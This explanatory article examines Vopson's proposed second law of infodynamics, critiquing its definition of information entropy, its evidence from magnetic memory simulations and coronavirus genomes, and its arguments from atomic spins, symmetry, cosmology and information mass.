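# Vopson's second law of infodynamics and the claim that it shows the universe is simulated

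## What the law says and which entropy it is about

The second law of infodynamics is a proposed law of physics under which the entropy of the information held in a physical system stays constant or falls over time. The name echoes the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy stays constant or rises. Physicists Melvin Vopson of the University of Portsmouth and Serban Lepadatu of the University of Central Lancashire proposed the law in *AIP Advances* in July 2022.

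Vopson and Lepadatu (2022), in *Second law of information dynamics*, based their case on a computer model of magnetic memory and on genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19. Vopson (2023) published *The second law of infodynamics and its implications for the simulated universe* in the same journal in October 2023. The paper extended the law to electrons in atoms, mathematical symmetry and the expanding universe, and argued that it supports the idea that our universe is a simulation. His book for general readers, *Reality Reloaded*, had come out ten days earlier. In April 2025 he published a derivation of Newtonian gravity that starts from the same law.

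All of this depends on a quantity that Vopson calls the entropy of information. He builds it from two older entropies, and the law's problems begin with how he combines them.

### The two older entropies, and Landauer's principle

Temperature, pressure and volume describe a litre of air in a closed box on the large scale, but an astronomical number of molecular arrangements would give the same readings. Thermodynamic entropy measures that number. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln Ω, where S is the entropy, Ω is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Vopson calls this quantity physical entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Air let into one corner of a room spreads out because spread-out arrangements vastly outnumber bunched-up ones. Entropy can still fall in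 one place, such as inside a refrigerator, if it rises at least as much elsewhere.

Shannon entropy comes from the theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Suppose a source produces symbols, each with some probability p. A rare symbol is more informative than a common one, and Shannon gave each symbol an information content of log₂(1/p) bits. The average over all the symbols is the Shannon entropy:

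H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Four equally likely letters give 2 bits per letter, the maximum for a four-letter alphabet. Calculating these values doesn't involve heat or temperature.

Physicists often write thermodynamic entropy as −k Σ p ln p, which is Shannon's sum in different units. The philosopher of science John Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, thinks this likeness is superficial because the expression only measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, as a variance does. He compares a single gas molecule roaming a chamber with the same molecule trapped in one half of it, where its position records a 0 or a 1. The roaming molecule's probabilities describe how often it visits each place, while the trapped molecule's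 express our ignorance of which half it is in. The trapped molecule works as a memory only because it stays in its half. Norton does not discuss Vopson, but his distinction matters for any theory that adds the two kinds of entropy together.

The usual link between them is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. At temperature T, erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Vopson and Lepadatu cite several laboratory confirmations and conclude that information is physical. The principle still has opponents, including Norton and Didier Lairez. In a December 2025 contribution to *Modern Perspectives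 on the Second Law of Thermodynamics and Infodynamics*, a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, Lairez argues that Landauer confused information with data.

In 2019, Vopson went beyond Landauer and proposed the mass-energy-information equivalence, under which a stored bit has a small mass of its own. No experiment has confirmed this, as he and Lepadatu acknowledge. The formula for the entropy of information does not depend on the proposal.

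### From 88 bits to a law

Vopson and Lepadatu start with a blank piece of magnetic material that has some thermodynamic entropy, S_phys. Someone then writes N bits onto it. On their account the writing superimposes new, information-bearing states on the physical ones that were already there, and these bring an entropy of their own, S_info. The total is a plain sum:

S_tot = S_phys + S_info

To put a number on S_info they take the count of distinct messages that N symbols can carry at H bits each, which is 2^(N·H), and insert it into Boltzmann's formula as Ω. That gives

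S_info = N · k ln 2 · H

and the proposed law is that this quantity never grows:

dS_info/dt ≤ 0

The worked example is the word INFORMATION. In standard computer code, its eleven letters take up 88 bits, of which 49 are zeros and 39 are ones. The Shannon entropy is therefore (49/88) log₂(88/49) + (39/88) log₂(88/39), or 0.991 bits per symbol, just under the maximum of 1. S_info, calculated from these counts without any measurement of heat, is about 8.3 × 10⁻²² joules per kelvin. The thermodynamic entropy of a gram of copper at room temperature is more than 10²⁰ times larger.

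Since k and ln 2 are constants, S_info can fall only if N or H falls. Vopson and Lepadatu interpret the fading of magnetic bits under thermal agitation as a fall in N. H falls when the symbols' frequencies become more unequal, which they report for coronavirus genomes of fixed length. In both cases, they say, a rise in thermodynamic entropy offsets the fall in S_info, so the second law of thermodynamics still holds. In 2023 Vopson added that S_info reaches a minimum at equilibrium.

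The second law of thermodynamics applies to isolated systems. Its proposed counterpart has no such condition, but it needs one because anyone who saves a file increases N. Vopson's answer is that information does not appear spontaneously "without external intervention (i.e., energy input)". That restriction would make sense for an untouched disk, but a virus multiplies inside a host cell by using the cell's energy and materials. The law would need a boundary that includes the virus and excludes the person saving a file, and Vopson does not define one in either paper.

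The 2023 version of the formula also contains an error. To cover any number n of distinct symbols, Vopson replaced the 2 with n, which makes the number of arrangements n^(N·H) and turns ln 2 into ln n, but he still measured H in bits. This makes no difference with two symbols. With the four letters of a genome, however, H can reach 2, so the formula gives up to 4^(2N) arrangements when only 4^N exist. The reference coronavirus genome, with 29,903 letters and an H of 1.957, has an S_info of about 40,564 in units of k by the 2022 formula and about 81,127 by the 2023 formula. Because the error doubles the value for every genome, it doesn't change whether a trend rises or falls.

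### Which probabilities?

A more serious difficulty is that Shannon entropy is defined for a probability distribution, and a disk or a genome does not by itself specify one. *Information, Entropy, Life, and the Universe* states that Shannon's measure applies to any well-defined distribution, while thermodynamic entropy applies to thermodynamically well-defined systems.

The entropy of the word INFORMATION, stored as 88 bits, depends heavily on the choice of probabilities. Vopson takes his from the frequencies of 0 and 1 within the string and gets 87.2 bits in total. A reader who knows only that the string is 88 bits long has 88 bits of uncertainty before reading it and none afterwards. If the reader knows that it spells an eleven-letter English word, and there are thirty thousand such words, the uncertainty before reading is about 15 bits. Another option is to measure the uncertainty about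 the state of the magnetic grains some time after the word is written. That uncertainty is close to zero right after writing and grows as heat flips grains at random.

So "the entropy of the information" in this patch of material could be 87 bits, 15 or none, and over time it could go up or down. A law about its change has to specify the distribution and explain why it should change in the direction claimed. Boltzmann's account of the gas does both. Its probabilities are assigned to molecular arrangements, and the motion of the molecules carries the gas towards the most numerous kinds of arrangement. For S_info, Vopson and Lepadatu have a reason in the magnetic case, where heat degrades the record. For the letters of a genome, they have no comparable mechanism and only suggest that an entropic force governs mutations.

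The independent researcher Harrison Crecraft (2024) makes much the same complaint in *The Second Law of Infodynamics*. He points out that a genome's entropy is zero for an observer who has just read it perfectly, provided nothing has mutated since, but at its maximum for an observer who starts with no knowledge, because every sequence is then equally likely. He concludes that statistical entropy of this kind is "ill defined, and it is not suitable to define a physical law".

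Even if letter frequencies are the right probabilities, H calculated from them does not depend on the order of the letters. In a 30,000-letter sequence that repeats ACGT, each letter makes up a quarter of the total, so H is 2 bits per letter, the highest possible value. Yet the whole sequence can be described briefly as ACGT written 7,500 times. Sorting the 88 bits in Vopson's own example so that the 49 zeros come before the 39 ones replaces the word with a trivial pattern, but H is still 0.991.

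The standard remedy in information theory is to calculate the joint entropy of the symbols. *The Physics of Information* distinguishes the entropy per molecule of a gas from the joint entropy of all its molecules, which takes their correlations into account. In the repeating sequence, only four pairs of neighbouring letters occur (AC, CG, GT and TA), so the entropy is 2 bits per pair, or 1 bit per letter. For blocks of eight letters it is a quarter of a bit per letter, and it approaches zero as the blocks get longer. Vopson likens a falling S_info to data compression, but a genome could become far more compressible without any change in S_info.

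Vopson does have a partial defence. Statistical physics allows the total entropy to be written as the entropy of a memory's contents plus the average entropy of everything else once those contents are known. But the probabilities in that identity range over all the messages the memory might contain, whereas Vopson's range over the symbols inside one message. His warning not to confuse H with S_info is fair, but S_info uses the same probabilities as H, so it has the same problem.

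The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder criticized the 2025 gravity paper more broadly, saying that it contradicts established principles about entropy and misinterprets the concept of information. Vopson (2025), in *Response to Sabine Hossenfelder’s Commentary on Vopson’s Paper*, replied that her video offered no explicit mathematical rebuttal and no counter-example. The repeating sequence, which anyone can check by hand, is a counter-example to any reading of S_info as a measure of compressibility.

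### Open questions and two revised versions

At the end of the 2022 paper, Vopson and Lepadatu leave open how information evolves in the universe as a whole, how physical and information entropy balance there, and how the law can be reconciled with the growth of biological information on Earth. They also do not explain how the law relates to how long information states take to decay and how long they are observed, or whether S_info can fluctuate once it has reached its minimum. The question about biology is particularly difficult for the law because life has produced longer genomes as well as shorter ones, and a longer genome has a larger N.

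Two authors have redefined "infodynamics". Crecraft set out to answer the open questions, and his version is about agents. He starts from exergy, the part of a system's energy that can do work on its surroundings. An observer must know the system's state to use all of its exergy. Crecraft calls the observer's shortfall in knowledge the information gap and measures it as ln(1/p), where p is the probability the observer had assigned to the system's actual state. The exergy the observer cannot use is kT times the gap.

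For example, if a piston has squeezed a gas into one half of a cylinder and the observer does not know which half, then p is ½, the gap is ln 2, and kT ln 2 of the stored energy is inaccessible until the observer finds out. In Crecraft's reformulated law, an external agent seeks to narrow this gap and so gain access to more exergy. The distribution is now explicitly the observer's, but the law no longer implies that S_info falls in disks, genomes or anything else. The law also depends on Crecraft's reworking of mechanics and thermodynamics, which includes a postulate that transitions between states tend to maximise the work and accessible energy they yield, so a physicist who rejects that framework has no reason to accept the law.

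Klaus Jaffe, of Simón Bolívar University in Venezuela, objects to the scope of Vopson's law as well as to its physics. In *Infodynamics, a Review*, Jaffe (2024) shows that the term "infodynamics" predates the law, citing earlier work by Stanley Salthe and Robert Ulanowicz. Salthe used it for the way a developing system accumulates informational constraints, and he expected this to make room for more informational entropy, which does not fit Vopson's account. Jaffe would limit Vopson's law to living systems and their products, where he takes falling information entropy to mean more order and hence more information. On Vopson's magnetic film, however, a falling S_info means that the data are disappearing. Jaffe also thinks "law" is a misleading word for the tendency of living things to gain information, since that tendency is part of what makes them living.

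Later the same year, Jaffe (2024) wrote more bluntly, in *Infodynamics, Information Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, that Vopson's mixing of heat with information has no basis in physics. He divides a system's total information into useful information, which helps the system produce free energy (energy available for work), and noise. He proposes that gains in useful information go together with gains in free energy, but he offers no one-way rule to replace Vopson's, because both useful information and noise can rise or fall in an irreversible process. He concedes that useful information can currently be distinguished from noise only by its effect on free energy, which makes the proposed link difficult to test.

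## Evidence from magnetic memory and virus genomes

Vopson and Lepadatu's two examples are a magnetic film, in which they say the number of symbols (N) falls, and the coronavirus genome, in which the Shannon entropy (H) falls.

### A word fading from a magnetic film

Vopson and Lepadatu simulated a magnetic film measuring 400 × 550 × 2 nanometres. They divided it into 88 squares, each 50 nanometres wide, one for each bit of the word INFORMATION. Magnetisation pointing up stands for 0 and down for 1. They started with random magnetisation at 300 K, wrote the whole word onto the film at once, and used a Monte Carlo program to imitate the effect of heat by making random changes.

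A magnetic grain resists flipping, and the average wait for a flip grows exponentially with the grain's volume. Grains of about 1.9 cubic nanometres would hold their direction for roughly ten years. Vopson and Lepadatu chose grains of 1 cubic nanometre, which last 1.5 seconds, to save computing time. Each step of the program stands for 1.5 seconds. After 1,990 steps, or about 50 minutes of simulated time, the word had gone. (The 2022 and 2023 papers give values for the material's magnetic stiffness that differ by a factor of 100. Neither produces a 1.5-second lifetime, but a value midway between them, 8.75 × 10⁷ joules per cubic metre, does. Both are probably misprints.)

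Magnetic records do decay like this, but the fall in S_info comes from how Vopson and Lepadatu count N. They treat H as 1 and set N to 88 while the word is legible and to 0 once it isn't. The film still has 88 squares at the end, and an instrument could measure the magnetisation of each.

A simpler memory with one grain per bit shows how much the result depends on that choice. Suppose all 88 grains start at 0, so H and S_info are both 0. Heat then flips grains at random. When a tenth of them have flipped, H is 0.47, and after a long time about half are ones and H is close to 1. If N stays at 88, S_info has risen from zero to nearly its maximum. If the grains instead start by storing the word INFORMATION, with an H of 0.991, S_info hardly changes. In either case, S_info falls to zero only if we stop counting the grains as bits.

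Vopson could reasonably reply that randomly flipped grains carry no information because nobody wrote them. But this reply concerns mutual information, a different quantity from S_info, which measures how much of what someone wrote a reader can recover. If the writer uses 0 and 1 equally often, a reader can recover 1 bit per grain at first, 0.53 bits when a tenth of the grains have flipped, and nothing when half have. Mutual information falls as a record decays, and by a standard theorem, random disturbance of the grains cannot increase it. Calculating it requires the original message as well as the film, whereas Vopson calculates S_info from the stored symbols alone.

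The thermodynamic entropy of the grains, meanwhile, rises as usual. Writing a bit lines up the 5,000 grains in a square, and heat scrambles them again into one of a vastly larger number of arrangements. Vopson accepted in 2023 that self-erasure is "a direct consequence of the second law of thermodynamics" and that his own law is "rather trivial and fully expected" in this case. The film therefore gives no reason to add a new law to physics, and the case for one depends on the genomes.

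### Ten genomes, and then a million

Substitutions replace one genetic letter with another, deletions remove letters and insertions add them. To keep N constant, Vopson and Lepadatu searched a public database for coronavirus genomes with exactly 29,903 letters, the length of the reference genome from Wuhan. They chose nine, collected over the next 22 months in places from Japan to Egypt. The number of substitutions relative to Wuhan rises from 0 to 49, while H falls from 1.95702 to 1.95626 bits per letter, although it increases in two of the nine steps from one genome to the next. Over the whole genome, H falls by about 23 bits out of 58,500, or 0.04%.

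A companion paper, *A Possible Information Entropic Law of Genetic Mutations* (Vopson, 2022), lists 17 genomes, including the original ten, and has more increases in H. When the genomes are ordered by number of substitutions, H rises in five of the 16 steps. All the later genomes still have a lower H than the Wuhan genome, except one whose printed value of 1.98657 is almost certainly a misprint for 1.95657.

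In 2023 Vopson acknowledged that the points in his graph of virus genomes "have been carefully selected to emphasize the linear trend", so the straightness of the line is not evidence of a law. Larger samples can still show whether H tends to fall.

Andy Walsh was one of the first people to check the ten entropy values, and he reproduced them all exactly in *Shannon information and COVID-19*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum. His biography on the site lists a doctorate in molecular microbiology and immunology and work on statistics for public health surveillance. He noticed that the later genomes did not contain all the mutations of the earlier ones, so the ten are not successive stages of a single lineage. He also pointed out that 12 extra letters would cancel the entire fall in entropy.

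Walsh then downloaded every complete genome that had a clear date and no unreadable letters, nearly 800,000 of them. H declined overall, as he reported in *Shannon information and COVID-19*, but it rose with the first Omicron variants in early 2022. In almost every week, some viruses were at or near the Wuhan value. Walsh posted this informal analysis on a forum, but mathematicians and a biotechnologist have since published a similar one.

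Formentin, Chignola and Favretti (2024), in *Optimal entropic properties of SARS-CoV-2 RNA sequences*, calculated H for about 950,000 genomes and found that mutations had lowered it in the overwhelming majority. The same pattern held among the roughly 5,600 genomes with exactly 29,903 letters. So Vopson was right that H has tended to fall in this virus, although his sample could not show it.

The entropy of the virus population, as opposed to that of single genomes, both rises and falls. *Quasi-equilibrium states and phase transitions in biological evolution* (2024) describes it growing as the virus diversifies, peaking when a new variant such as Delta or Omicron starts to displace the old one, and dropping once the new variant has taken over. Anyone proposing a law about "the information entropy" of the virus would have to explain why the single-genome measure is the right one.

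### Why H fell

In *Shannon information and COVID-19*, Dan Eastwood, another participant in the forum discussion, described a spreadsheet with 40 letters, ten of each kind. He changed one letter at random, recalculated H and repeated this more than 400 times. H often drifted down for a while and then jumped up. He concluded that Vopson's trend was probably a downward stretch of a random walk.

The spreadsheet is a poor model of the virus, though. Its sequence starts at maximum entropy, so the first substitution has to lower H. The sequence is also so short that this one substitution lowers H by 0.0036, nearly five times the virus's total drop over 22 months.

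The base counts of the real genome are evidence against the idea that equally likely substitutions caused the fall in entropy. The reference sequence has 8,954 As, 5,492 Cs, 5,863 Gs and 9,594 Us (databases write U as T). If every letter were equally likely to mutate into any of the other three, substitutions would hit common letters more often than rare ones and make the frequencies more equal. The total N·H would then rise by about 0.12 bits per substitution on average. The expected rise after 49 substitutions is about 6 bits, give or take 4, but Vopson's last genome shows a fall of 23 bits. Favretti (2024) argues more generally, in *Entropic Dynamics of Mutations in SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Sequences*, that the fall in entropy shows that some mutations are more likely than others.

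Virologists had already identified the main bias in this virus's mutations, which is that C changes to U far more often than U changes to C. Since U is the most common letter and C the rarest, each C-to-U change makes the frequencies more unequal and alters N·H by log₂(5,492/9,594), or −0.80 bits. A surplus of about 28 C-to-U changes over U-to-C changes would account for the whole fall. The first mutated genome on Vopson's list allows an exact check, because he names its four substitutions, three C to U and one G to U. Together they should lower N·H by 3.1 bits, which matches the fall he reports.

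Average mutation rates give an estimate of the entropy loss for the other genomes. According to *Mutational spectrum of SARS-CoV-2 during the global pandemic*, C-to-U changes make up 46.5% of substitutions, U-to-C 9.4%, G-to-U 18.2% and U-to-G 1.3%. These figures imply a loss of about 0.42 bits per substitution. The table compares that estimate with the loss calculated from Vopson and Lepadatu's published entropies.

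| Months after December 2019 | Country | Substitutions | H (bits per letter) | Change in N·H (bits) | Change expected from mutation bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | China | 0 | 1.95702 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Japan | 4 | 1.95692 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| 5 | Spain | 7 | 1.95692 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| 7 | South Korea | 9 | 1.95693 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| 10 | Ecuador | 19 | 1.95671 | −9.5 | −8.0 |
| 14 | USA | 25 | 1.95666 | −10.8 | −10.5 |
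| 14 | USA | 26 | 1.95657 | −13.5 | −10.9 |
| 16 | USA | 32 | 1.95657 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| 20 | Egypt | 40 | 1.95646 | −16.9 | −16.7 |
| 22 | Egypt | 49 | 1.95626 | −22.8 | −20.5 |

The estimate leaves out the remaining quarter of substitutions and uses no parameters fitted to these ten genomes. It still accounts for about 90% of the final fall.

### Is the bias itself the new law?

Vopson could accept all this and say that an entropic force causes the surplus of C-to-U changes. Formentin and colleagues come close to giving that idea some support. They found that some variants have almost the lowest entropy possible for genomes whose letter frequencies have moved that far from Wuhan's, and they wrote that the origin of the "force" behind this was still unexplained. But they also simulated mutation with a program that picks a letter at random and changes it according to rates estimated from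 real genomes. The program contains no rule about entropy, yet its genomes follow the same minimum-entropy curve, so biased mutation rates are enough to produce it.

The pattern of mutations also seems inconsistent with an entropic force. A is much more common than G, so turning a G into an A lowers N·H by 0.61 bits, about three quarters as much as turning a C into a U. A force that lowered entropy should favour both changes. *C→U transition biases in SARS-CoV-2* (Simmonds, 2024) compared mutations in ten lineages, using 2,000 genomes for most of them, and corrected for how common each letter is. C-to-U changes were 4.1 to 9.9 times as frequent as the reverse, but G-to-A changes were only 1.0 to 1.49 times as frequent as the reverse.

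Simmonds found no such C-to-U excess in related bat viruses, though the bat data are sparser and the viruses more distantly related to one another. In coronavirus lineages that had spread to deer, the ratio was 14.4, higher than in humans. He concludes that the host causes the bias. If a universal law of information caused it instead, there would be no obvious reason for bat viruses to lack it.

The leading candidates for the cause of the bias toward C-to-U mutations are the APOBEC enzymes, which defend cells against viruses by chemically converting C to U. In cell-culture experiments described in *Convergent Evolution and Host-Limiting Impacts of SARS-CoV-2 Revealed by Cellular Experiments*, C-to-U changes grew from about 3% to 27% of mutations as the virus passed repeatedly through cells. But Simmonds found that most of the altered sites lack the neighbouring letter preferred by APOBEC3A,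 the enzyme considered most likely to be responsible. *Mutational Asymmetries in the SARS-CoV-2 Genome May Lead to Increased Hydrophobicity* lists spontaneous chemical decay of C and ultraviolet light among the alternatives. Biologists have measured the bias well but haven't agreed on its cause. All these candidates act on particular letters, and none depends on the entropy of the genome.

The speed of the fall is another problem for a permanent law. At the rate in the table, a genome with equal letter frequencies would drop from 2 bits per letter to the Wuhan value in about a century. A participant in the forum discussion noticed this, and Walsh agreed that the decline could not be a long-term trend. The decline makes more sense as a virus adjusting to a new host with different mutation pressures.

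A genome with more Cs than Us would distinguish the two explanations. In such a genome, C-to-U changes would raise H until the two letters were equally common. An entropic force should therefore reverse the bias, while an enzyme that attacks C should still cause C-to-U changes. Vopson has tested the mutation law on only one virus and acknowledges that it needs checking in other organisms.

### What "random" means

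Vopson also claims that the trend challenges the Darwinian view that mutations are random and might allow scientists to predict them. In his 2022 paper on mutations, he correctly defines random mutations as those that occur regardless of whether they benefit the organism, but then says that random mutations should not correlate with any other parameter. That doesn't follow, because random outcomes need not be equally likely. A loaded die is still random, and a C can be more likely to mutate than a G without the mutation being any more likely to help the virus.

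In the open reviews of Vopson's paper *A Possible Information Entropic Law of Genetic Mutations*, an anonymous referee opposed publication and wrote that "no molecular biologist would be shocked" to learn that copying enzymes make some errors more often than others. The referee also suggested that the virus was settling into a new state after changing hosts. Vopson replied by asking why the new state always had lower entropy. For this virus, entropy falls because the favoured mutation turns the rarest letter in its genome into the most common one.

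The bias does make mutations slightly predictable. A guess that the next substitution will be C to U will be right nearly half the time, but it doesn't identify which of the more than 5,000 Cs will change. Vopson proposes narrowing this down by dividing the genome into short windows and calculating H for each. He concedes that in some genomes only 70–80% of mutations lower the entropy of their window. This is not much better than the known biases would give, because C-to-U and G-to-U changes, which usually lower the entropy, already make up 65% of substitutions.

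Entropy is even less useful for telling whether a mutation is beneficial, an application Vopson suggested in an interview for GEN's *What drives new mutations*. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein gave a simple example on the Peaceful Science forum, in *Genetic Mutations and Information Entropy*. As a beneficial gene variant spreads from 1% to 50% of a population, the population's entropy rises. Entropy then falls as the variant spreads further, even though fitness increases throughout.

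### Deletions and shrinking genomes

In 2023 Vopson added evidence that N falls too. Of the 4.48 million complete coronavirus sequences he reported from 2020 and 2021, 48,450 had at least 29,903 letters, and only one of those had more. He concluded that "98.92% of all mutations took place via 'deletion'".

The percentage is the share of sequences shorter than the Wuhan reference, not a count of mutations. A sequence can be short without any deletion in the virus, because laboratories often fail to read the two ends of the genome, and many leave out the run of 33 As at the end of the reference. Simmonds excluded the ends from his main analysis because of poor coverage and possible reading errors. The total is also suspicious. Vopson says he excluded sequences with undetermined letters, but Walsh did the same, as did Formentin and colleagues, and each had fewer than a million sequences left,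 even though their data ran beyond 2021.

Comparing genome lengths also hides insertions. The first Omicron lineage, BA.1, appeared in the last weeks of Vopson's search period with a nine-letter insertion in the gene for its spike protein. BA.1 had also lost more than nine letters elsewhere, so its genome is shorter than the reference and Vopson's method counts it as a deletion. A proper test would align each genome with the reference and count insertions and deletions separately. Deletions might well outnumber insertions, but not necessarily by 99 to 1.

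Vopson's other example is an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Vopson writes that the genome of a virus kept in ideal conditions shrank from 4,500 letters to 218 over 74 generations, a reduction he calls "interesting and unexplained". He seems to have combined two results from the same laboratory. In the original 1967 experiment, the RNA had lost 83% of its length by the 74th transfer, while the 218-letter molecule comes from a 1972 paper.

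The reduction also has a well-known explanation. Spiegelman's group put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new RNA. After a round of copying, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. There were no bacteria to infect, and the experimenters supplied the copying enzyme, so the RNA's genes were useless. Shorter molecules took less time to copy, so they left more copies in each tube and came to outnumber the longer ones. The final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. *Protein engineering* reports that it multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

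Natural selection therefore explains why the RNA shrank and why it kept the part it did. When the group added a drug that hinders copying, selection favoured resistance instead, and after 25 transfers the RNA had acquired three substitutions that made it less sensitive to the drug.

Selection can preserve longer genomes when the extra genes are useful. Cells sometimes copy a stretch of DNA twice by mistake, and the spare gene can evolve a new function. The APOBEC3 enzymes suspected of editing the coronavirus come from a gene family that expanded this way. Humans have seven of these genes and mice have one, and Simmonds notes that biologists think the expansion in primates was a response to retroviruses. Duplicating 10,000 letters adds nearly 20,000 bits to N·H, almost a thousand times as many as Vopson's last coronavirus genome had lost.

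## Theoretical arguments from atoms, symmetry, the expanding universe and gravity

Vopson's case for a universal law comes mostly from theory. His 2023 paper contains three theoretical arguments, and his 2025 paper on gravity adds a fourth.

### Electrons in atoms

Electrons in an atom occupy orbitals. An orbital holds at most two electrons, which must have opposite spins, up and down. Orbitals of equal energy form groups called subshells. A p subshell has three orbitals, so three electrons can occupy one each, or two can share an orbital. Under Hund's rule, which the German physicist Friedrich Hund formulated from observations in 1927, the lowest-energy arrangement has the largest total spin. In nitrogen, which has three p electrons, all three spins are parallel.

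Vopson treats the spins as a message in a two-letter alphabet. Three parallel spins have an H of 0, while two up and one down have an H of 0.918 bits. He repeats the calculation for every possible number of electrons in four types of subshell, the largest of which holds 14 electrons. Wherever more than one arrangement is possible, the one that obeys Hund's rule has the lowest H. He concludes that the law appears to be "the real driving force behind Hund's rule".

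In Vopson's scheme, for a fixed number of electrons, the arrangement with the largest total spin must also have the lowest H. Total spin is half the difference between the numbers of up and down spins, and H is highest when those numbers are equal and falls steadily as they move apart. All his agreeing cases follow from this one algebraic relationship.

An independent test needs a case where energy favours the higher H. An isolated iron(II) ion has six d electrons, five up and one down, which gives an H of 0.65. In some compounds, such as potassium ferrocyanide, the neighbouring atoms split the five d orbitals into three of lower energy and two of higher energy. The gap is so large that all six electrons pair up in the lower three, leaving three up and three down, so H is 1, the maximum. Some other iron(II) compounds switch between the two arrangements as the temperature changes, and cooling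 takes them from 0.65 to 1.

Helium would be a counterexample even if Vopson limited the argument to free atoms, which Hund's rule describes. In a free helium atom at its lowest energy, both electrons share one orbital with opposite spins, so H is again 1. Parallel spins would lower H to 0, but one electron would have to move to a higher orbital, which takes nearly 20 electronvolts. Vopson calls this subshell trivial because two electrons have only one way to fill it, but that assumes both electrons must stay in it.

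H also depends on the axis along which we measure the spins. A nitrogen atom's total spin can have four orientations relative to that axis, all with the same energy. In two of them, a measurement finds one electron's spin pointing opposite to the other two, so H is 0.918 even though the atom obeys Hund's rule.

Vopson mentions two existing explanations of the rule. Electrons in separate orbitals may repel each other less, or the nucleus may attract them more strongly because they shield one another less. Both explanations are about energy, so they allow for helium and ferrocyanide, where pairing electrons takes less energy than putting them in separate orbitals.

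### Symmetric shapes

To explain why symmetry is common in nature, Vopson describes a triangle by six labels, one for each side and angle. In an irregular triangle all six differ, and H is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits per label. An isosceles triangle has two equal sides and two equal angles, so H falls to 1.918. An equilateral triangle has one side length and one angle, each appearing three times, so H is 1. For four-sided shapes, H ranges from 3 bits for an irregular one to 1 bit for a square. Vopson concludes that nature tends towards symmetry because the law minimises H.

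The score measures how often labels repeat, and a mirror line makes labels repeat by forcing the sides it swaps to be equal, so symmetry lowers the score by construction. The score doesn't follow symmetry exactly. Vopson's table includes two trapeziums with one mirror line each, but the one with three equal sides scores 1.905 and the other scores 2.25. The calculation also doesn't involve any change over time, such as an irregular triangle becoming equilateral.

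Real materials often lose symmetry when they change. A liquid looks the same, on average, after any shift or rotation, while a crystal looks the same only after certain ones. Water therefore becomes less symmetric when it freezes, although its thermodynamic entropy falls. Vopson might prefer to judge symmetry by the positions of the molecules at one instant, which would make the crystal more symmetric than the liquid. But by that measure, a salt crystal loses symmetry when it dissolves spontaneously in an insulated flask of water.

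An earlier theory also linked symmetry to a law of falling information. *The Nature of the Chemical Process. 1. Symmetry Evolution*, from 2001, contains a "second law of information theory" under which the information in an isolated system decreases to a minimum. In that theory, entropy and information always add up to the same total, so saying that information falls is the same as saying that entropy rises. The theory also associates perfect symmetry with maximum entropy, as one would expect from the liquid and the crystal.

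### The expanding universe

Vopson's cosmological argument also relies on a fixed total. The universe has nothing outside it to exchange heat with, so dQ, the heat flowing in, is zero. He infers from dQ = T dS, where T is temperature, that the universe's total entropy S never changes. Yet he also says that expansion must raise physical entropy, because more space allows more arrangements of matter. He calls this conflict the "Entropic Paradox" and resolves it by proposing that S_info falls exactly as fast as physical entropy rises, which would make the second law of infodynamics "a cosmological necessity".

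But *On the Supposed Mass of Entropy and That of Information* (2024) explains that dQ = T dS holds only for reversible changes, those gentle enough to run backwards. In an irreversible change, entropy rises by more than dQ/T. Suppose a partition confines a mole of gas to one half of an insulated box, and the other half is empty. If someone removes the partition, the gas spreads out without exchanging heat, and its entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin. By Vopson's reasoning, the box would need a hidden entropy that fell by the same amount.

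Reversible expansion creates no paradox either. The radiation left over from the Big Bang expands almost reversibly. When distances double, its volume grows eightfold and its temperature halves. Its entropy is proportional to volume times the cube of temperature, so the entropy stays the same. The universe's entropy rises through irreversible processes, such as the burning of stars and the growth of black holes. *A New Census of the Universe’s Entropy* (2024) includes both in its inventory.

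Black holes also show how much information entropy the argument would need. The standard formula gives the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way an entropy of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ in units of k. Vopson has conjectured that every elementary particle stores information about itself. *Support for the simulation hypothesis?* (2025), a page of blog posts from the Information Physics Institute, which Vopson co-founded, gives 1.509 bits for an electron. At that rate, the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would hold about 10⁸¹ bits. Losing all of them would offset less than a billionth of that black hole's entropy. Vopson could look for more bits in space itself, but he would have to show that their entropy falls by the right amount.

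Vopson (2025), in *Is gravity evidence of a computational universe?*, still describes the law as a cosmological necessity. He cites the 2023 derivation and a four-page January 2025 paper on the same subject.

### A mass for every bit

The gravity paper also relies on the mass-energy-information equivalence. Erasing a bit releases heat, according to Landauer's principle. Vopson treats this heat as energy that belonged to the bit. AIP's *Testable theory suggests information has mass* explains his reasoning that anything with energy must have mass. Dividing the bit's energy, kT ln 2, by the speed of light squared gives 3.19 × 10⁻³⁸ kilograms per bit at 300 K. A full one-terabyte hard drive would then be heavier than an empty one by about the mass of one heavy atom.

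But the heat doesn't have to come from the bit. When we slowly compress a gas at constant temperature, its entropy falls. All the work we do on it leaves as heat, so its internal energy and mass stay the same. A metal spring does gain mass when compressed, because the forces between its atoms store energy. According to *On the Supposed Mass of Entropy and That of Information*, a set of independent bits is like the gas. Lairez (2025), in *Disentangling Brillouin’s negentropy law of information and Landauer’s law on data erasure*, prefers Léon Brillouin's link between information and energy, which concerns what an observer knows about a system, not the physical bits that hold data.

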